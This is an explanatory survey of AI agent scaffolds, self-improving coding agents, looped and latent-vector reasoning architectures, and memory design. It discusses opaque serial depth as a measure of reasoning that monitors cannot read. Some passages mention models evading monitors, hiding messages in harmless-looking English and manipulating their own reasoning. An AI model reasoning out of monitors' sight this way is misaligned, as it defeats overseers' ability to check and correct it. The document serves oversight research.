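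In theory, deep recursion should help with some problems. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a model with a fixed, shallow depth of recursion can solve no more problems than one that manages a single context well, for example by summarizing. With unlimited depth, a model with the same context size can solve much harder problems, including some that take exponentially many steps. The theorem doesn't show whether a real model would divide such a problem correctly, and running exponentially many steps would be impractical anyway.

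### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

People designed the RLM scaffold, but an agent can also search for a better scaffold itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe, starts with an archive containing one simple coding agent. It then repeats this loop:

1. Software picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
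2. The parent examines logs of its own test runs and proposes an improvement to its code.
3. The parent edits a copy of its code to make the improvement, which produces a new agent.
4. Software tests the new agent on coding tasks, starting with ten and adding more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents lets later versions build on ideas that didn't help at first. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes included better editing tools, better handling of long contexts and a step in which the agent reviews its work. The system did worse without the archive of earlier agents, and also when the original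 agent made all the changes instead of its descendants.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the edits, and the weights never changed. The agents could change their prompts, tools and workflow, but not the search loop. Later systems vary the loop. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine also factors in how well an agent's descendants perform, while Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools during a task.

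A gain of 30 points is impressive, but it started from a deliberately basic agent, and better models have since achieved more with equally basic scaffolds. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 with only a command line solved 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 93% of 391 others. Some of this may be memorization, since Zhang, Hu and colleagues think models have probably trained on the benchmark.

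### The Bitter Lesson and the case for scaffolds

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued that general methods that can use ever more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go and speech recognition. Applied to language models, his argument suggests that hand-built scaffolds help only until better models make them unnecessary.

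These gains looked large in 2023. Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, including scaffolds and better prompts. They estimated that most of these techniques raised benchmark scores more than using five times as much training compute would have. But those estimates are for models that are now several generations old.

*Language Models will be Scaffolds* (Zhang, 2026) predicts that the language models people use in the near future will be what they now call scaffolds. Alex Zhang, who is also first author on the RLM paper, argues that today's networks can do much more than people usually get out of them. Zhang defines a language model as any probabilistic function from text to text, so an RLM counts as one. The essay doesn't reject scaling, and Zhang expects developers to train models specifically to work as RLMs. So the two essays conflict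 only over whether the structure outside the network will remain useful.

Several scaffold techniques have become less useful as models learned to do the same thing themselves. Evaluators once had to ask models to think step by step. Some benchmark prompts still include the instruction, but Epoch AI finds that prompt wording usually matters little for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks. Specialized tools may also be becoming less useful. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, Claude Opus 5 solved about as many of the hardest tasks as before. Switching to a version of Claude Code from a year earlier made no real difference either. Debate between agents is also much less appealing if one agent can use the same number of tokens to reason for longer.

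Recursion has moved only partly into the weights. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 examples of a larger model working as a recursive language model (RLM). Although the examples came from tasks unrelated to the four main test tasks, the training improved Qwen3-8B's performance as an RLM on those four by a median of 28% and made it more than three times faster. The weights now contain more of the skill of dividing up a problem, but the model still needs the Python session to hold the input and run the code. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also studies models that learn to use recursion. The model's context contains only the subproblem it is working on, and an external stack holds the unfinished ones.

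Training can make a model more dependent on its scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on examples from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another.

Some jobs have stayed outside the weights. The network only produces text, so other software still has to run its commands and store its files, even if better models use that software more skilfully.

The Bitter Lesson therefore applies better to the parts of a scaffold that guide a model's reasoning than to the parts that store data or run code. Sutton's argument doesn't require the second kind to disappear, since a Python session is a general way to use more computation. RLMs contain both kinds. The model chooses how to divide a problem, but a prompt written by people encourages it to do so, which can hurt performance when the model could have read the input directly. Kimi K2 did better without the RLM scaffold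 on texts of up to 65,000 tokens, but the BrowseComp-Plus inputs, at 6 to 11 million tokens, were far too long for GPT-5 to read directly.

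## How much can a model reason without writing its steps down?

A scaffold can extend a model's reasoning by calling the model again or running code for it. Within a single run, the network's design limits how many steps the model can do in a row. In a standard transformer, the limit is low enough that long reasoning has to pass through written text, which people can read. Newer designs loosen the limit by letting unfinished reasoning continue as vectors instead of text.

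### Steps that have to wait for each other

Suppose someone starts with a seven-digit number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this with each result for 100 steps. They can't start the fiftieth step before finishing the forty-ninth, because that result determines whether to halve or triple. But enough helpers could add up 100 numbers in seven rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the 50 sums in pairs, and so on.

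A transformer handles the addition easily, because each layer does many calculations at once. This doesn't help with the halving and tripling, because each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose a network has 60 layers and needs two of them for each step. It can do at most 30 steps in one run. If it then writes down the number it has reached, the next run can read that number at the first layer and do another 30. By writing down three intermediate results, the model can reach step 100. A real model would write results down more often, because one mistake spoils every later step.

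The text has to contain the intermediate result. A row of dots would give the network more vectors to process in parallel, but in a standard transformer it wouldn't feed that result back to the first layer.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) connects this limit to complexity theory. If widely believed conjectures hold, computations with few sequential steps can't solve some problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently, including a standard form of planning. These results describe what happens as problems grow, so they don't establish how far ahead a particular 60-layer model can plan without writing its steps down.

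### How much a token can carry

A standard model uses its last vector only to choose a token, and nothing but that token returns to the first layer. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most

log₂(200,000) ≈ 17.6 bits

A vector of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each has a raw capacity of

8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits

or about 7,400 times as much.

Both figures overstate the information a model can use. A token carries 17.6 bits only if all 200,000 tokens are equally likely, but in ordinary text most are nearly impossible at any given point. The vector's numbers depend on each other, and later layers can't reliably distinguish vectors that differ only by tiny amounts. Some developers add random noise to such vectors during training to make the model less sensitive to small errors. If a number lies between −1 and 1 and the noise shifts it by up to 0.02 either way, only about 50 values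 remain clearly distinct. The number then carries less than 6 bits instead of 16, and any dependence between the numbers lowers the vector's total further.

A standard model also keeps more than the token, because its KV cache stores computation from each layer. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes this stored computation as "depth-frozen". If layer 40 has worked out step 20 of the number problem, the model can use that result for later tokens only in the layers above 40. It can't send the result back to layer 1 and process it through another 60 layers unless it writes the result down.

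### Looped transformers

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, runs a token's vectors through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. Raschka, an AI researcher, describes several examples.

| Model | Layers in the loop | Passes | Layer runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Recurrent-depth model with 3.5 billion parameters (2025) | 4, between 2 initial and 2 final layers | 32 (adjustable) | 132 |

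Developers train such a model much like an ordinary model with more layers, except that each repeated layer accumulates gradients from all its passes. Researchers randomly varied the number of passes while training the 2025 recurrent-depth model. Whoever runs the model can then choose 8, 32 or 64 passes, or let the software stop when another pass barely changes the next-token probabilities.

The benefit of extra passes depends on the task. In the 2025 model, scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, levelled off after about eight passes, while scores in mathematics and coding kept improving. Raschka also describes experiments in which looping improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much information the model had memorised. This makes sense, since looping adds computation but no new weights for storing facts.

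Looping saves memory for the weights, but running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once, and needs as large a KV cache. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the two passes, but the model got worse. They also found that a third pass brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

Estimates of how much compute looping saves vary widely. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) mentions studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. SMELT, a September 2026 study summarised by Raschka, kept the computation per token, total parameters and cache about equal between the two kinds of model. It estimated that looping reduced the training compute needed to reach a given loss by 6.8% to 18%. This estimate is more useful to a developer deciding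 how to spend a fixed budget.

### Coconut

Looping gives each token a few more passes, but the next token still starts from text. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, removes the text between reasoning steps. It feeds the vector from the last layer straight into the first layer as the next input. After a set number of these latent steps, the model goes back to writing tokens and gives its answer.

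Training starts with problems that have written solutions. The researchers first replace the opening step of each solution with latent steps, then the first two steps, and so on. The loss covers only the text that remains, so the training data doesn't specify what a latent step should contain. Gradients pass back through the latent vectors, and the weights are adjusted so that these vectors help the model predict the remaining text.

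Hao and colleagues tested Coconut, which uses latent steps instead of written ones, on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Latent steps helped with the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, but less than written reasoning did. GPT-2 scored 16.5% with no reasoning, 34.1% with Coconut and 42.9% with written reasoning, though Coconut used about a third as many steps as the written version. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require searching through many connections, Coconut scored 97.0% and written reasoning 77.5%.

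Coconut's main disadvantage is that its latent steps can't be trained in parallel. When developers train a standard transformer on an 8,192-token text, they already know every token, and each layer needs only lower-layer results from earlier tokens, so the hardware can process all 8,192 positions at once. If each position depended on the previous position's last-layer output, training would take 8,192 runs in sequence. Looped transformers usually avoid this problem because each pass needs only results from the same or earlier passes. Coconut's latent sequences are short enough to keep the number of runs manageable, but thousands of latent steps would require too many.

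### Full-bandwidth transformers

Wang and colleagues found a way to recover most of the parallelism. Their full-bandwidth transformer still writes a token at every step, but it also feeds back the last layer's vector. If *h* is that vector and *e* is the vector for the new token, the next input is

(*W*ₕ*h*) ⊙ σ(*W*ₑ*e*)

Here *W*ₕ and *W*ₑ are trained matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. The token controls how much of each part of the old vector gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation needed to write a token.

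For training, Wang and colleagues run the model over the whole text several times:

1. The first pass is ordinary. It produces a last-layer vector for every position at once.
2. Software moves these vectors one position to the right and combines them with the known tokens.
3. The model processes the whole text again, in parallel, with the combined inputs.
4. Some batches repeat this for a third pass. Training improves the next-token predictions from every pass.

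This only approximates the real feedback loop, because with three passes, a vector can influence only the next two positions. A model trained with one and two passes became unstable when researchers ran the loop for longer, but using three passes in 3% of batches made it stable. Wang and colleagues don't know exactly why three passes are enough.

The trained models have 1 billion parameters. The table gives percentage scores after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. On the coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, a problem counts as solved if any of three attempts works.

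| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt read twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| MBPP | 40.3 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 |

The full-bandwidth model was trained on 400 billion tokens, but its extra passes used as much compute as standard training on 600 billion. The standard model trained on 400 billion tokens is therefore too weak a comparison. The trillion-token model used about two thirds more training compute than the full-bandwidth model, but the full-bandwidth model still beat it on three of the four tests when allowed to read the prompt twice. Comparing results with feedback on and off in the same weights isolates the effect of the vector, which added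 between 0.7 and 3.6 points.

Before instruction tuning, the model often wrote shorter reasoning when feedback was on, as one would expect if some of the reasoning was happening in the vector. The effect was weaker after tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model went back to writing everything out because the tuning examples came from models that reason in text.

A service that has saved only the text of a conversation can't rebuild the KV cache in one pass, because it no longer has the vectors. In a test on four answers, three passes recovered the cache almost exactly. Reinforcement learning is harder because developers often need the probability the current model assigns to an answer that another version generated, and calculating it exactly would require replaying the answer token by token. Wang and colleagues propose reusing recorded vectors or making a few parallel passes, but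 they haven't tested either in reinforcement learning.

Related designs are appearing quickly, including *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), which feeds back the outputs of individual parts of each layer as well as the final vector. But developers can already get longer reasoning by training models to write more. This approach keeps training parallel and has worked at the largest scale, whereas the evidence for full vector feedback comes from much smaller models.

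### Measuring opaque serial depth

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to compare these designs. They measure a system's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation it can do without passing through a readable intermediate step. They break the network into simple operations with at most two inputs each and find the longest path between readable points. Adding *n* numbers in pairs takes about log₂ *n* operations in a row, so making a layer wider increases depth only slowly. Finding the shortest equivalent calculation is usually intractable, so published figures are upper limits. Theirs range from 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model they analysed to 11,662 for the largest.

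Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own version on September 10, 2026. The November paper, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), sets stricter rules for what counts as readable. The model must have learned the meaning of its outputs from material that people can understand, such as text, code or images. Developers must not add outputs without such a meaning, or change the model so that it treats the outputs as another kind of data. Training must not send gradients back through the outputs. These rules exclude Coconut's vectors, mixtures of several tokens and invented tokens with no human meaning.

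For a standard transformer, their measure is roughly

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and the hidden size is the length of the vectors that pass between layers. With 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a sequence of 131,072 tokens, this gives

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

Doubling the sequence length adds only 60. Changing what happens between tokens makes a much larger difference.

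| How the 60-layer model reasons | Approximate opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Writes every token, for any length of answer | 5,160 |
| Runs its middle 30 layers four times per token | 12,900 |
| Runs all 60 layers four times per token | 20,640 |
| Takes 10,000 latent steps in a row | 51,600,000 |

For comparison, Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available model with written reasoning whose depth exceeds 17,000. They estimate that ordinary scaling would raise depth by about 22% a year if training compute keeps growing fivefold annually. At that rate, four full loops would increase depth as much as about seven years of scaling, and 10,000 latent steps as much as about 46 years.

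Wang and colleagues point out that their full-bandwidth model doesn't fundamentally lengthen the total chain of computation while writing, because a standard model that writes 10,000 tokens also runs its layers 10,000 times. The standard model's chain passes through a readable token between runs, while the full-bandwidth model also has an unbroken path through vectors. Its opaque depth is therefore about as high as Coconut's, even though it writes normal text throughout.

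### Text memories and vector memories

Suppose the invoicing agent saves a written note at the end of each session and reads it at the start of the next. The opaque chain ends at the note, so its depth is still 5,160 after 1,000 sessions. If the agent instead saves a last-layer vector, feeds it into its first layer in the next session, and then saves an updated vector, the chain continues across sessions. Even with only one run per session, its depth reaches 5.16 million after 1,000 sessions.

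An ordinary saved KV cache doesn't raise the depth of reasoning a model can do without writing its steps down, because a result from layer 40 can be used only in layers above 40. Encryption doesn't affect the depth either. The encrypted item in Codex raises it if the item contains vectors that re-enter at the first layer, but not if it contains text, even though the user can't read that text.

Weight updates during a task can also extend the chain of reasoning that a model completes without writing its steps down. Sheffield and colleagues count these updates as part of the model's reasoning because they could carry results from late layers back to early ones. They are particularly concerned about designs like the test-time training of Tandon and colleagues, in which an outer loop trains the model to make its own updates useful. They treat training between tasks as a separate process and don't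 count it.

### What the measure misses

Developers can calculate this version of opaque depth before they train a model, from its architecture and their plans for training and using it. But this means the measure ignores how readable the reasoning turns out to be. A chain of thought that reinforcement learning has garbled still counts as text. Researchers can also train a model to do in one run what it used to write out in several steps, so it does more unwritten reasoning at the same depth. Some text diffusion models, which revise a whole passage at once, also have low opaque depth by this measure, although Sheffield and colleagues expect their reasoning to be harder to follow.

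The measure can also overstate the danger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a small normalisation calculation so often that it adds about 12,200 to one path through the network:

61 layers × 2 calculations × 100 = 12,200

Each calculation uses only 16 numbers from earlier layers and has no trained weights, so it can't contain hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3 is less clear-cut. It partly replaces ordinary attention with a recurrent mechanism that increases its depth, which they consider somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

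Depth is also a poor measure of how much reasoning happens in parallel. A thousand recurrent models that exchange vectors could do far more hidden work than one model running for the same time, with about the same depth. For this case, Sheffield and colleagues suggest measuring the total computation across models that aren't separated by readable text.

### What OpenAI has said about Astra

At the start of September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, and would make less of its thinking visible. Other accounts identified the technique as recurrent depth. According to Kahn, OpenAI used it in part of the model, and several OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

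In a statement that Raschka reproduces, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". His statement doesn't mention looping. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but notes that OpenAI could instead have doubled the number of ordinary layers. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still wrote only that reporting suggests Astra uses looping.

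GPT-4's depth is also unpublished, so the statement gives only a ratio. If GPT-4 had a depth of 5,160, as in the worked example, Astra could have up to 10,320. That would allow two loops of the same 60 layers, but not four. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that the models just before Astra were shallower than GPT-4, so they put Astra's possible increase over those models at two or three times.

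Pachocki's figure would rule out thousands of latent steps in a row if it covers a whole answer, not just one token. The distinction can matter even for a model with few loops. Suppose a model makes ten passes per token but has cache space for only five, so the sixth pass overwrites the first pass's results. The first pass on the next token then reads the sixth pass's results. Reasoning can then move from late passes back to early ones, and the opaque chain grows with every token. No public evidence shows that Astra works this way, but OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to rule it out.

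OpenAI acknowledges that Astra could evade its monitors in adversarial conditions, but the architecture may not be the cause. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives other reasons why monitoring chains of thought is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, and they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pre-training also lets them solve more problems without writing down their steps, which could happen in a standard transformer of unchanged depth.

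## Which arrangement are future systems likely to favour?

Some forecasters expect a small model with a vast store of text and tools. Others expect large models that keep learning in their weights, or a mixture of the two. They disagree about where a system will keep what it learns. Another prediction is that systems will think and remember in vectors instead of text. This is mainly about whether people can read those thoughts and memories, so it could come true alongside any of the others.

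### A small model with a vast context

BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described his ideal at a June 2025 conference as "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities". It would run very fast, with a trillion tokens of context and access to every tool imaginable. Altman said OpenAI wasn't about to ship such a system, but that AI was heading in that direction. He called using a model as a database slow, expensive and "very broken". In another talk, summarised in Sequoia's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), he imagined a ChatGPT that remembers a user's whole life, including conversations and emails.

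Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, calls a similar idea the "cognitive core". His post proposing it, quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, describes a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* reports that the model would run all the time on every personal computer. A forum post, *A Technique of Pure Reason*, had suggested much the same idea a few weeks earlier.

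Karpathy explained his reasons in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks large models spend most of their capacity memorising a poor-quality internet, and that these memories interfere with their use of general patterns. He suggested that a strong model could clean up the training data, and that developers could then train a small model to imitate a better one. In a 2024 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he had already argued that models must get larger before they can get smaller, so today's very large models are consistent with his view. He guessed that a core might need a billion parameters, including some basic knowledge, because if you have to look everything up, you "can't think in your head".

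A calculation by Patel is consistent with this. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights can hold about 0.07 bits per training token. Its KV cache takes up about 320 kilobytes for each token in the context, or about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the context to working memory. But the calculation measures storage space, not useful information. The ratio would also fall to about 100,000 with a cache as compact as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's.

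The forecast depends on reasoning being separable from knowledge, which nobody has shown. Goedecke points out in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that bigger models are generally better, and not only at recalling facts. Patel's counterexample is gpt-oss-20b, which he considers far better than the original GPT-4 at a small fraction of its size. This comparison shows that developers can match an older model's ability with a much smaller one, but not that a small model can match the best large model of its own time.

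A trillion tokens of context would also be hard to provide. Even at 890 bytes per token, the cache would take 890 TB, which would fill the memory of more than 4,600 B200 GPUs. At Claude Fable 5.2's price for cached input, one call would cost $200,000. A tiny model would be cheaper, but it would still have to search most of that context instead of reading it, so in practice Altman's "context" would mostly be external memory with a good search system.

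### Large models that keep learning

The commenter who argued with Leahy in 2023 expected an AGI to gain more by modifying itself than by spreading its work over many calls. Google Research's sleep framework is one attempt to let a model keep learning in its weights. Karpathy also sees a need for this, although he wants a core with little memory. He told Patel that language models have nothing like human sleep, during which he thinks the brain distils the day's events into its connections. He suggested that each person might have a LoRA adapter for this purpose.

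DeepSeek may also be working on continual learning. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a transcript of a May investor meeting, attributed to the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in which continual learning is central to DeepSeek's research. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, and even if it is accurate, continual learning doesn't have to happen in weights.

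For this forecast to come true, models would have to absorb years of updates without forgetting, and developers would need a cheap way to check each update. Karpathy argues that if a model writes ten reflections on a chapter, they come out nearly the same, and that a model gets worse if it trains on too much of its own output. This could hurt SEAL and the sleep framework, because both rely on text that the model generates, and the published tests are too short to rule this out. Separate weights for each user would also reduce the savings from batching.

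### A mix with occasional consolidation

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that modular memory is the key to agents that keep learning. They propose combining a core model that holds general knowledge and skills, a working memory that holds whatever matters to the current task, and a long-term memory that keeps facts and experiences between tasks.

While the system is working, it decides whether to search long-term memory and how much computation to spend. After it responds, it decides what to store. Occasionally, once it has gathered enough experience, it stops to consolidate. It replays stored experiences, trains the core model on them, and compresses or discards some of the records. Dorovatas and colleagues want this training to teach skills rather than facts. Because updates are rare, the core has fewer chances to forget.

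They reject a frozen model with an ever longer context because long contexts are expensive and make reasoning less reliable. They reject constant weight updates because each one needs careful tuning and can cause forgetting, and because separate adapters are hard to merge. They believe that combining the two would cost less over time than either alone, but they offer no calculation or experiment to support this. The break-even estimates for training support part of the claim, since putting text into the weights is cheaper only if the model would otherwise read it thousands of times.

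The proposal depends on good decisions about what to consolidate and when. Dorovatas and colleagues allow either fixed or learned rules for this, and if the Bitter Lesson applies here, learned rules should eventually outperform fixed ones. They also suggest that the system could discard records after the weights have absorbed them. This saves space, but it is risky because it removes the easiest way to find out where a behaviour came from.

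### Thinking and remembering in vectors

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes a leading company adopting "neuralese recurrence and memory". The recurrence feeds vectors back into the model, as in Coconut, and the memory stores bundles of vectors instead of written notes. Some bundles last for one task, while others are shared by all agents working for the same person, company or profession.

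These memory banks are outside the weights, so the scenario is closer to Altman's forecast than it first appears, except that people can't read what the memory banks contain.

*AI 2027* guesses that companies had held back from vector feedback because it prevents parallel training and brought only small gains. It forecasts a much better trade-off by April 2027, as techniques improve and developers do more of the training after pre-training. Full-bandwidth transformers have since recovered most of the lost parallelism, though only in models with 1 billion parameters. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives reasons for doubt that include the lack of any version that works at scale and the delay that deep recurrent models add. In favour of the transition, it notes that vector reasoning is strictly more powerful in the limit.

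Even *AI 2027* allows for other outcomes. Models might learn an efficient artificial language, or write English that looks harmless to monitors but carries hidden messages. They might also still be reasoning in mostly faithful English when they automate AI research, which *AI 2027* says would make misaligned goals much easier to notice. AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) assesses only what the scenario said about 2025, so it doesn't settle which outcome is likely.

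### Six considerations

Whether a system should store a piece of information in its weights or externally depends on how often the information changes, how often the system reuses it and how many users share it. The choice also depends on whether the information is a fact or a skill, whether someone must be able to delete or audit it, and whether it must survive a change of model.

| | Small core with text and tools | Learning in weights | Mix with consolidation | Vector memory |
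|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Changes often** | Replace the record | Retrain, and check that the old fact is gone | Replace the record | Recompute the vectors |
| **Reused often** | Read it every time | Train once | Move it into the weights | Read it every time, perhaps in less space |
| **Many users** | One model, separate records | Cheap if all share the weights | Shared skills, separate records | One model, separate vectors |
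| **Skill, not fact** | Works if someone can write it down | Strong | Strong after consolidation | Promising |
| **Deletion and audit** | Easy | Hard | Easy until consolidation | Deletion can be easy, audit is hard |
| **Change of model** | Text survives | Needs new training | Records survive | Usually needs rebuilding |

Several of these entries follow the comparison by Dorovatas and colleagues, who distinguish memories with a separate slot for each item from networks that store many items in the same weights. Deleting a slot is easy even if it contains vectors, but removing one item from shared weights can damage others. They also note that any model can read text, but one model can't directly interpret another's KV cache.

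Erasing an agent's memory can be useful even when nobody can read it. In *AI 2027*, overseers do this and then ask the agent the same question in a different form, to see whether its answers agree.

### A price list, a surgeon's assistant and a research team

The easiest case is a company's price list, which belongs in a database. It changes every month, it contains exact figures, and if a customer disputes an invoice, the company has to show which price applied on that date. A database can meet all these needs and works with any model. Cartridges and test-time training both tended to lose exact details, so neither compressed vectors nor weights would replace it well. Even a model that learns constantly in its weights should therefore keep some information outside them, so this case is little help in deciding which forecast is right.

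The surgeon's assistant is a harder case. Suppose an AI system watches 300 two-hour operations a year and learns to warn of trouble. At 250 tokens per second of video, ten years of operations come to 5.4 billion tokens. Storage isn't the obstacle, because Altman's trillion-token context could hold that more than 180 times over, and a cache as compact as DeepSeek's would take only 4.8 TB.

An AI surgical assistant can look up an operation in which a vessel tore, but it also needs the skill to notice the slight change in tissue that comes before a tear. That skill may depend on thousands of operations, and a surgeon may be unable to put it into words, so training on recordings of operations seems better suited to teaching it than notes. The skill is also useful to every surgeon, so many hospitals could share the cost of training and testing it. Details specific to one surgeon, such as preferred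 instruments, can stay in a note.

Over ten years, the hospital would probably change models several times. An adapter trained for one network won't work with the next, so the recordings are the part worth keeping. They also make it easier to remove a patient's data. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can delete the recording at once and leave it out when it trains the next version from a fresh base model. If it only updated the old weights, the patient's data would keep influencing them. The mix with consolidation suits this case best, as long as the system keeps its records.

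The third case is a team of 100 agents working on one research problem for three weeks. If each writes ten 500-token notes a day, the team produces 10.5 million tokens, more than ten times what fits into a million-token window. The agents will have to search or condense their notes.

If 100 agents each make 200 calls a day, a note that every call needs is read 20,000 times a day. That is often enough to justify training the model on it, even at Claude Fable 5.2's prices for cached input. But research findings change by the hour. When an agent discovers that a lemma recorded yesterday is false, the team can delete it from a written log immediately, while removing it from the weights would take more training and testing.

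Vectors have their best chance in this case because all the agents can run the same model and the memory doesn't need to outlast the project. Dorovatas and colleagues cite work in which agents with the same model shared KV caches, and other work in which saved caches of earlier reasoning helped more on related problems than summaries did. Whether the loss of readability matters depends on the problem. A proof checker can verify a finished proof without any record of how the agents found it, but an overseer who wants to know what else they have been planning is much better served by a written log.

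### What laboratories did in 2026

The agent memory that companies released in 2026 was mostly external text. Anthropic's November article on agent memory is about knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the article, says this knowledge is stored in files, notes and knowledge bases, while the model's weights stay the same.

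The same report describes a test with the game Pokémon Red. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps, spent much of its effort searching them and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files and won four badges, and Opus 5.5 finished the game. The newer models are better at both playing and taking notes, so the comparison doesn't show how much keeping fewer files helped. The effect of notes is clearer in one case, where Claude kept falling into the same trap because a note gave the wrong location for a building. Claude found and corrected the note while "dreaming", a process in which it reviews its old logs between sessions.

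Anthropic also had Claude organise company documents into a linked wiki. The Korean summary *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026) reports that, on 25 questions, Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with the wiki and search, compared with 53% with search alone. The wiki brought no clear benefit on a task that usually needed only one document, and building and maintaining it took extra computation. Some of the work that Dorovatas and colleagues assign to consolidation can therefore happen in text, without training.

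Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) applies the same approach to agents that run indefinitely. Such an agent is inactive most of the time. When an event triggers it, it does some work and saves information for the next run before stopping again. Anthropic attributes the renewed interest in these agents to models with better judgement and to falling costs. On one benchmark of long coding jobs, Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5.

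Some users prefer external text for reasons unrelated to performance. Karpathy (2026) praised a personal wiki made of ordinary files because its owner can inspect it and use it with any company's AI. Companies may be less keen on memory that makes it easy for customers to leave.

Learning in weights has had less commercial success. Cursor's frequent updates pool experience from many users, the sleep framework is still research, and OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new customers. This is good evidence about what works now but weaker evidence about the 2030s, because companies may be waiting for a reliable way to update weights.

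### What would count against each forecast

For the next few years, a mix of weights and external state seems most likely, though a looser one than Dorovatas and colleagues propose. Developers would retrain shared weights on pooled experience and keep each customer's facts and lessons outside the weights. They already do much of this. Separate weights for every user are less likely, because external notes are cheaper to serve and easier to correct.

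The mix would look unnecessary if either half did as well alone. For example, an agent with fixed weights might keep gaining skill from its notes for years, as fast as one that also trained on them. The equal-budget test that Xu and colleagues proposed could provide early evidence.

The case for a small core would be weaker if large models kept beating small ones on problems that need little knowledge, even when both had the same tools, documents and computing budget. A small model's failure at trivia wouldn't weaken the case, because Karpathy expects the model to look up such facts.

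The case for continual learning in weights would weaken if well-funded attempts repeatedly produced models that still lost old skills after months of varied work, or that cost more to test than they saved. If providers solved both problems but still offered only shared versions, that would count against personal weights but not against the wider forecast.

Vector reasoning is the hardest to judge. *AI 2027* would have been wrong about it if large models with vector feedback did no better than standard ones trained with the same compute, or if models still wrote their reasoning in faithful English while doing most AI research. The main considerations against vectors are that they make it harder to read the reasoning and to switch to a different model, but a company in a close race might accept both for better performance. Outsiders might not find out quickly if it did, as the uncertainty about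 Astra shows.

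## How well can overseers still read a model's reasoning?

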